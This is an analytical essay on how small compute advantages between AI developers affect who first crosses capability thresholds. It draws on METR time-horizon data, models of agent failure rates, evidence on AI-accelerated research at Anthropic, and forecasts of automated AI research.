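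Making the task longer hurts only an agent with a less than 50% chance of moving forward at each step. Suppose success is 100 steps ahead and failure is still 20 steps behind. The agent with a 55% chance per step still succeeds 98% of the time, while the chance of success for the agent with 45% falls to about two in a billion. A developer whose agent passed 50% first could suddenly become able to complete many long tasks.

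The toy model assumes that the agent can undo any mistake and that its chance of going forward never depends on what has already happened. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the second assumption failed for models that answered without reasoning, because each mistake made the next one more likely. Asking these models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, but the researchers counted any mistake as failure, so they did not measure whether the models could undo their mistakes.

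People can also add recovery from outside by checking each step and retrying it once if it fails. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, an error rate of 1% becomes 0.01%, and the feasible length rises from 69 steps to about 6,900. Squaring the error rate also doubles β, so W drops from 29,000 to about 170. But a follower can set up such checks too, and a hundredfold increase in length is far larger than the 13% increase the leader gets from its extra compute.

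Checking step by step is easiest when the work splits into independent pieces, but METR tries to exclude such work from its measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, can be a single long task.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

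METR estimates time horizons by fitting a curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple rule, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This rule fitted the early data roughly as well as METR's curve. Under it, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

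The rule implies that an agent's 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. GPT-5 fits less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, but a constant failure rate would put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes.

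Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord cautioned that this could also happen if the people tested differed in ability.

Later work seemed to find some of the same pattern in AI agents. As Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts, an analysis by Hamilton fitted curves of the form

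success = exp(−(t/s)^κ),

where t is the task's length, s sets the scale, and κ describes how the failure rate changes. A κ of 1 means a constant rate, and anything lower means a rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord then gave up the constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates decline during a task.

The value of κ matters a great deal for anyone who needs high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes if κ is 1, but only two minutes if κ is 0.6. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

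Zhao proves that a falling failure rate can't establish recovery. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, half are hard, and agents fail at a constant rate on each kind. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes come from the easy kind, so the combined curve flattens and the failure rate appears to fall. A wide enough mix of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the failure rate rose within every task.

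Repeated runs of the same task show that tasks differ greatly in difficulty for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six runs per task, and if every task had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result only 3% of the time. Zhao describes an anonymous study that used repeated runs to allow for these differences in difficulty and found values of κ above 1, which would mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on.

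Even that conclusion assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's experiments cast doubt on this. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. The models did worse on the first half of the longer task than on the same steps in the shorter one. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. Long tasks can therefore be harder than the chain formula implies, even before the first mistake.

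The repeated runs also suggest that single tasks may have much narrower transitions than METR's curve. If a leader's average success rate is 4 points higher than a follower's, the leader could be slightly better at every task, or it could always succeed at four tasks in every hundred at which the follower always fails. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to run the same tasks on models with closely spaced amounts of compute.

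### What time horizons imply for a small margin

METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, and the 50% and 80% horizons grew at almost exactly the same pace. In the web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord adds that horizons at every success rate can grow by the same factor only if the failure rate falls by that factor throughout the task. METR's data therefore suggest that the failure rate was halving every seven months. Effective compute was also growing exponentially, so the failure rate was falling as a power of effective compute.

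Under the straight-line law, accuracy would have approached 100% at a steady pace, and horizons would have followed a hyperbola, growing without limit as a definite date approached. METR fitted a hyperbola to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, but an exponential curve fitted much better.

Growth has since become faster, but the data still favour the power law, probably with a larger exponent than before. On a hyperbola, the doubling time would have kept shrinking. *METR Time Horizons* put it at about 3.5 months for models released in 2025, and METR's update of November 2026 puts it at about 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

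If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months implies a β of about 0.73. A 1.5-fold compute margin would then make the leader's time horizon 34% longer. With a constant failure rate, W would be about 70, and the leader's success rate would exceed the follower's by at most 11 percentage points. GPT-5's success rate falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies, and on a curve of that shape the largest gap would be about 6 points. Both gaps would be smaller if effective compute has been growing faster than 24-fold a year.

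A 34% difference is too small for METR's measurements to detect reliably at the frontier. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

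The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible errors in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed doubling times by less than 10%. Such errors would mostly move both rivals' horizons together, so they affect the ratio of those horizons less than noise in each model's own score does.

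The same ratio between two horizons can also reflect a large or small difference in ability, depending on how long the horizons are. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. A slight improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but going from 30 minutes to five hours took a much larger one. Two close rivals could have had very different horizons while they were in the range of two to 30 minutes, which frontier models have now passed.

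METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. They did worse on work that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

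Agents do much worse on the work that companies give them. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks. A shorter horizon alone would not change the proportional effect of a compute margin, since r^β doesn't depend on the horizon's length. But Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, β is smaller for real research than for METR's tasks, and a 1.5-fold margin would lengthen the leader's horizon by less than 34%.

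The ability to recover from mistakes could still create narrow thresholds in some kinds of work. An agent can only correct a mistake it can detect, and mistakes are easiest to detect when a program fails its tests or a computer rejects a step in a proof. A poor choice of research direction may take months to notice. A small compute advantage is therefore more likely to separate rivals on long tasks with quick, automatic checks than on long tasks that depend on judgment.

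## Is automated AI research a threshold, and how sharply is it crossed?

The first developer to have AI that does AI research also makes its next improvements faster. Most other abilities don't have this effect. For example, if a leader's model learns to finish week-long programming jobs, a rival six weeks behind has the same ability six weeks later. How much automated research helps the leader depends on which stage of automation counts as the threshold and how much progress speeds up at that stage.

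### Three places to draw the line

The least demanding candidate is AI that replaces a company's coders. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an Automated Coder as AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. All three belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They track coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and expected the part above 1 to double every five months. He guessed that a company would choose the AI over its engineers once uplift reached about 20, which would happen in May 2028 on those numbers.

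The company's preference switches at a single point, but the uplift that determines it rises gradually. On Kokotajlo's numbers, a follower six weeks behind would have an uplift of about 16 when the leader reached 20.

A superhuman AI researcher needs coding ability and research taste, the judgment to choose which experiments are worth running. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

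Both definitions compare AI with people. A third threshold, which Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth have done most to develop, concerns returns to research: does each improvement yield more than enough research capacity to find the next one? Let ρ be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easy ideas have gone, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/ρ) times as much effort as the last. Therefore

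time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/ρ − 1).

At ρ = 1, the extra capacity exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so the pace stays constant. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and below 1, it takes more.

| ρ | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Fifth doubling, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months |
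| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.5 months |

Research slows down when ρ is below 1 and keeps speeding up when ρ is above 1, much as a chain reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. But the pace of research doesn't jump as ρ passes 1. At ρ = 1.2, progress needs four more doublings before it is even 60% faster. ρ mostly describes the research problem, so two rivals working on the same problem have about the same ρ whatever their compute, though they can differ in how much of the research their AI does.

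*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends the condition to research that AI has only partly automated. The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, counting both the growing difficulty of new ideas and the help from more capable AI. In the paper's rough calibration, this requires each additional ECI point to raise research productivity by 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the actual figure has been about 9%, though according to the paper it seems to be rising.

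Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can arrive separately. If ρ is below 1, full automation gives a burst of progress that fades, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up research while companies keep adding compute, so faster progress alone doesn't show that anyone has passed the critical value. METR (2026) found "recursive self-improvement" used for any feedback at all, for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and for research with no humans involved.

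### What happens to a six-week lead

Suppose the leader is a month and a half ahead, about what a 1.5-fold compute margin gives at 24-fold annual growth. When it crosses the threshold, its research speeds up tenfold (m = 10). By the time the follower crosses, a month and a half later, the leader has made as much progress as it would have in 15 months at the old pace.

After that both sides move at the new pace and the gap stays at 15 months. More generally, if the follower retraces the leader's path with a fixed lag, the gap is whatever the leader has done during the last lag:

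gap = lag × the leader's average pace over the lag.

This formula doesn't depend on how the leader reached its current pace. A gradual ramp to m = 10 produces the same gap as a sudden step, but later. In the table, the ramp raises the pace evenly from 1 to 10 over 18 months, and the gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Months since the leader began to speed up | Gap after a step | Gap during a ramp |
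|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 15 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 15 | 9.9 |
| 19.5 | 15 | 15 |

Fifteen months of progress at the old pace is a 53-fold difference in effective compute. For an ability with a transition width of 100, the largest gap in success rates rises from 10 percentage points to 74. The follower still reaches each ability six weeks after the leader, so the leader doesn't hold any one ability alone for longer. But at any moment the leader has about ten times as many abilities that the follower lacks, and the follower has less chance to study or defend against one before the next appears. With a ramp, the follower gets more than a year's warning that this is happening.

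The fixed lag follows from assuming that each side's pace depends only on how far it has already got and that each side makes its own discoveries. If discoveries leak at once, both sides' algorithms improve together, so the leader keeps only its 1.5-fold margin, which the follower closes in four or five days at ten times the pace. Automated research therefore favours a close follower if discoveries leak and the leader if they don't.

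The assumption about pace also fails if compute drives research. Chips run the AI researchers and their experiments, so a leader with 1.5 times as many chips can run more of both. If research output is proportional to compute, progress that takes the leader six months takes the follower nine, and the follower's lag grows from a month and a half to four and a half months. If output rises with the square root of compute, the lag grows to just under three months. In both cases, even a small compute advantage lengthens the periods when only the leader is past a threshold, and these periods keep getting longer as long as each side depends on its own research.

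Other limits hold m down. If a fifth of the time in AI research goes on experiments that AI can't shorten, m can't exceed 5, however fast the rest becomes, and a six-week lag can't grow beyond seven and a half months of progress at the old pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also emphasizes the delay between improving a model and getting better research out of it. If a developer needs three months to turn discoveries into a new model, a follower six weeks behind will cross the threshold before the leader has finished the first model built at the faster pace, so the gap still opens, but later. When Lifland and colleagues added training time to their forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

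### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on the current value of m is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but didn't test the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free tokens.

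METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. It based the estimate partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

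Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, but warned that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training models, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

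Outsiders can't check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers. The redactions cover material that includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. But if Anthropic is right that rivals could use the evidence, its research is fast partly because it knows things they don't, which is the condition under which a six-week lead can grow.

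### The dispute over Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises at different levels of risk, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026) summarises its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than more compute or other inputs.

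In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

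In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic then said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had already met that threshold.

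The published estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is compatible with either answer, and crediting AI with 80% of the increase lowers it to about 1.7. However, the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so Cotra's reading fits the wording better if the overall pace has doubled. In any case, nothing special happens to research at a factor of 2. METR (2026) had made a related criticism in May, that Anthropic's previous risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

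### From a doubled pace to forecasts for 2027

Doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra notes that better algorithms are only one source of progress and that AI has not made compute grow faster, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. With the growth rates used for the six-week window (fourfold a year for compute and sixfold for algorithms), they must improve 2.8 times as fast.

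Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas also takes compute. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so Cotra estimates that progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. She then raises her guess to about ten times, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day, because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

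Other evidence on labour varies widely. METR's study of programmers found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 4x. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day has risen eightfold. Using standard economic models, he argues that the uplift from coding agents alone is above 2x if that code is as good and as concise as before, though he says some colleagues disagree.

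By the same arithmetic, reaching m = 10 while compute grows at its old rate would require algorithms to improve 17 times as fast. That would take about 290 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

Cotra argues that the acceleration may compound, since better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. A naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. How much compounding adds can be seen by starting from a pace of 2 and following three simple rules for the next twelve months, with the follower always six weeks behind:

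| How the pace changes | Progress in 12 months, in years at the old pace | Gap at the end, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| It doubles every year | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| It doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 3.4 | 8.6 |

Under the last rule, progress in theory becomes infinite after 17 months. But after twelve months, the three rules differ by less than a factor of two in total progress, which is about the width of METR's 95% interval for the past year. With measurements this noisy, researchers might not be able to tell which rule is right until shortly before it matters a great deal.

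The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. It calculates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman AI researcher:

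| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of each research task AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

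The forecasters also use a toy model of Davidson's, which points to 2027 but assumes that the returns condition holds. The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data, its staff's impressions or METR's reading of both. The earliest date also becomes later when the forecasters require their model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

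The group acknowledges that the news fitted its own model badly. Three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The forecasters examined possible reasons but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. In August, Eli Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder, the less demanding milestone, was January 2030. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model had shifted the group's results by three to five years in the other direction. Forecasts that move this far on one report or one change of method are weak evidence for a particular year, but the forecasters were right to change theirs because their old model had made what METR observed very unlikely.

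### Why the acceleration might not compound

The need for experiments is the most serious obstacle. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the benefits of the most valuable algorithmic advances appear only at large scale. Multi-query attention, for instance, saves memory that small models don't run short of, so its benefits were hard to see when researchers introduced it in 2019. Josephson's team tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5, whereas the transformer cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more in large models. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results, even if their ideas were brilliant.

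Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson answers that the "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. Both could be right, in which case a shortage of chips would lower m for everyone and leave the side with more chips somewhat better at finding large advances. But a leader with 1.5 times the compute can test ideas at only 1.5 times the scale, so it would rarely find an advance that its rival could not.

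The acceleration may also cover only some kinds of task, as the earlier one with reasoning models apparently did. WeirdML V2 was the only measure on which Epoch AI saw no sign of that earlier acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on such conditions. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of problems hard enough to separate its best models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows for AI that becomes very good at improving benchmark scores while advancing slowly elsewhere. Even such uneven progress could widen the gap between rivals in programming and mathematics.

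METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The supporting analysis is redacted, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. The economists' case is also more about timing than limits. In September they estimated that the feedback was at three fifths of the strength it needed, and rising. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not reconcile the two camps, because they interpret the same data through different assumptions about how AI research works.

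### A step or a ramp?

Claude Mythos Preview's jump in score probably came more from its size than from automated research, although Anthropic's released models alone could suggest a sudden step in progress. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old rate. Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than Opus, and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was only one point above the line.

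Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores kept rising at the faster rate once METR added unreleased models, which makes it hard to argue for a single step. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well, though a jump alone doesn't. If so, less of the past year's gain came from a lasting change of pace, which matters for the size of m.

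AI's speed-up of AI research seems to rise steeply but continuously. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that it rose from a factor of 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. A follower on the same path six weeks behind would then have had a speed-up of just under 1.6 when the leader reached 1.7. Its six-week lag would have amounted to about two and a half months of progress at the pace before AI began to help, instead of one and a half.

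That record comes from one company and covers the period before AI could make major contributions to model training on its own. If AI gains that ability within a single model generation, the ramp could steepen suddenly. The AECI would be slow to show it because it measures models that research has already produced.

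## How far compute decides who crosses first

A follower with two thirds of the leader's compute is six weeks behind only if its algorithms and data are as good as the leader's. That will rarely be exactly true, and a fairly ordinary difference in efficiency can put the developer with less compute ahead.

### The odds for the side with more compute

Since the side with more compute may not lead, call the two sides the larger and the smaller developer. The smaller one has more effective compute if its methods are more than r times as efficient. Let D be the natural logarithm of the smaller developer's efficiency divided by the larger one's. The larger developer crosses first whenever D is less than ln r. If D follows a normal curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, then

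chance that the larger developer crosses first = Φ(ln r / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

σ describes how far apart two rivals' efficiencies usually are. If σ = ln 2, they are within a factor of two of each other about 68% of the time. A 1.5-fold compute margin then gives the larger developer a 72% chance of crossing first, and a tenfold margin gives it more than 99.9%.

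| Compute margin r | σ = ln 1.5 | σ = ln 2 | σ = ln 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 72% | 60% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 94% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |

Differences in efficiency also lengthen the average wait between the two crossings. With r = 1.5, σ = ln 2 and 24-fold annual growth in effective compute, they raise it from one and a half months to about two and a half. But in 28% of cases, the smaller developer crosses first and has the ability alone during the wait.

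The formula assumes that neither side is more efficient on average, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. With the same labour and 1.5 times the research compute, the larger developer improves its software 20% faster. If the smaller developer's efficiency grows sixfold a year and neither side learns from the other, the larger developer is 1.43 times as efficient after a year, and its advantage in effective compute has grown from 1.5 times to about 2.1 times. With σ = ln 2, this raises its chance of crossing first from 72% to 86%.

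The developer with less compute can also be the more efficient one on average. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the company trains models more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), although he can't see their data. If the smaller developer is typically 1.5 times as efficient, a 1.5-fold compute advantage gives the larger one only even odds of crossing first.

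### How one might estimate σ

Davidson describes how a company could measure its efficiency gains. In his hypothetical example, the company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model. Its methods have therefore become about three times as efficient.

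The same calculation could compare two companies. Each would estimate how much compute its own methods need to match the other's model, then divide by the compute the other used. The standard deviation of the logarithms of many such ratios would estimate σ. But companies usually keep their training compute secret and measure loss on different text. The lack of a shared test set looks like the easier problem to solve, because Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could build one fairly easily.

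Public estimates allow rough comparisons of developers' efficiency. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations and that of OpenAI's o1, much more speculatively, at 4 × 10^25. R1 roughly matched o1 four months after OpenAI first released it. At sixfold annual growth in efficiency, four months explain a factor of 1.8 of this tenfold gap, which leaves a more than fivefold difference in efficiency in DeepSeek's favour. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* says the developers of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for poor algorithms. People remember such cases because they are extreme, so a σ based on them would be too high.

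Another approach is to look at how long rivals take to benefit from a major idea. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that the ECI trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while the trend for Anthropic's models did so only in late 2025. He suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, whereas METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, Anthropic spent about a year at half the new pace and so lost half a year of progress. With effective compute growing 24-fold a year, that loss would equal a factor of about five in effective compute.

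Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, so apparently the company wasn't held back by not knowing the idea. Getting the full benefit may take much longer than getting a first version to work.

A σ of around ln 2 seems reasonable for rivals that already use similar methods. Just after a breakthrough, σ may be closer to ln 5, in which case a developer with a third of its rival's compute would still have a one-in-four chance of crossing first.

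### How fast algorithms and data improve

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that rapid algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

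Compute can strongly influence who crosses first even when most progress comes from algorithms. If every developer made the same discoveries at the same time, σ would be zero and the side with more compute would always cross first, even if algorithms accounted for nearly all progress. But when developers adopt discoveries at different times, a given delay puts a developer further behind if algorithms are improving faster. Methods that are three months out of date are less efficient by a factor of 1.6 if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, but only 1.3 if it grows threefold.

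Estimates of the rate differ widely. Ho and colleagues got their sixfold figure by combining the trend in capability scores with data on training compute, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from better software, according to Epoch AI's page on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Using the models that reached each level with the least compute, it finds that the requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, for pretraining alone, was threefold.

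A follower with fixed compute would close a 1.5-fold deficit in 4.4 months if efficiency grew threefold a year, 2.7 months at sixfold and 1.2 months at sixtyfold. The commenter who mentioned Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B objects that these two models drive the high estimates, because it is easy to improve on an inefficient model. That is a good reason not to apply the sixtyfold rate to the whole frontier, but it matters less for a follower that only wants to match one rival's inefficient model.

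Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate improvements in data from improvements in models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because loss depends on which text each model has seen. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

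This is far below sixfold, but the experiment covered only public pretraining methods in very small runs. Patel and Han also warn that the balance may be different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity and benefit more from carefully chosen text, while many model improvements mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. If data still accounts for a large part of progress at the frontier, σ may stay high even when ideas spread quickly, because a company can keep its data private after rivals learn how its network is built.

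Compute and algorithms may also be hard to separate because spending on one produces the other. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model investment in compute as also producing algorithmic progress, and derive that the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute. In such a model, a rival whose compute grows more slowly falls further behind over time. A constant 1.5-fold compute advantage doesn't compound, because both sides' compute grows at the same rate.

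### The loss records

Two companies have published enough to show how unevenly efficiency can improve within one developer. OpenAI was the first, publishing the losses of 13 models. Pachocki acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent.

Loss stayed nearly flat for a long time after GPT-4, which had a loss of about 0.91. Mowshowitz notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception at 0.876. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and reached 0.761 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An unreleased model from November 2026 has a loss of 0.732.

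Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold acceleration, but that figure depends on how they fitted the trend, and other fits give four to ten times. Mowshowitz mentions some doubts about the data, since OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and says the set of test code is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

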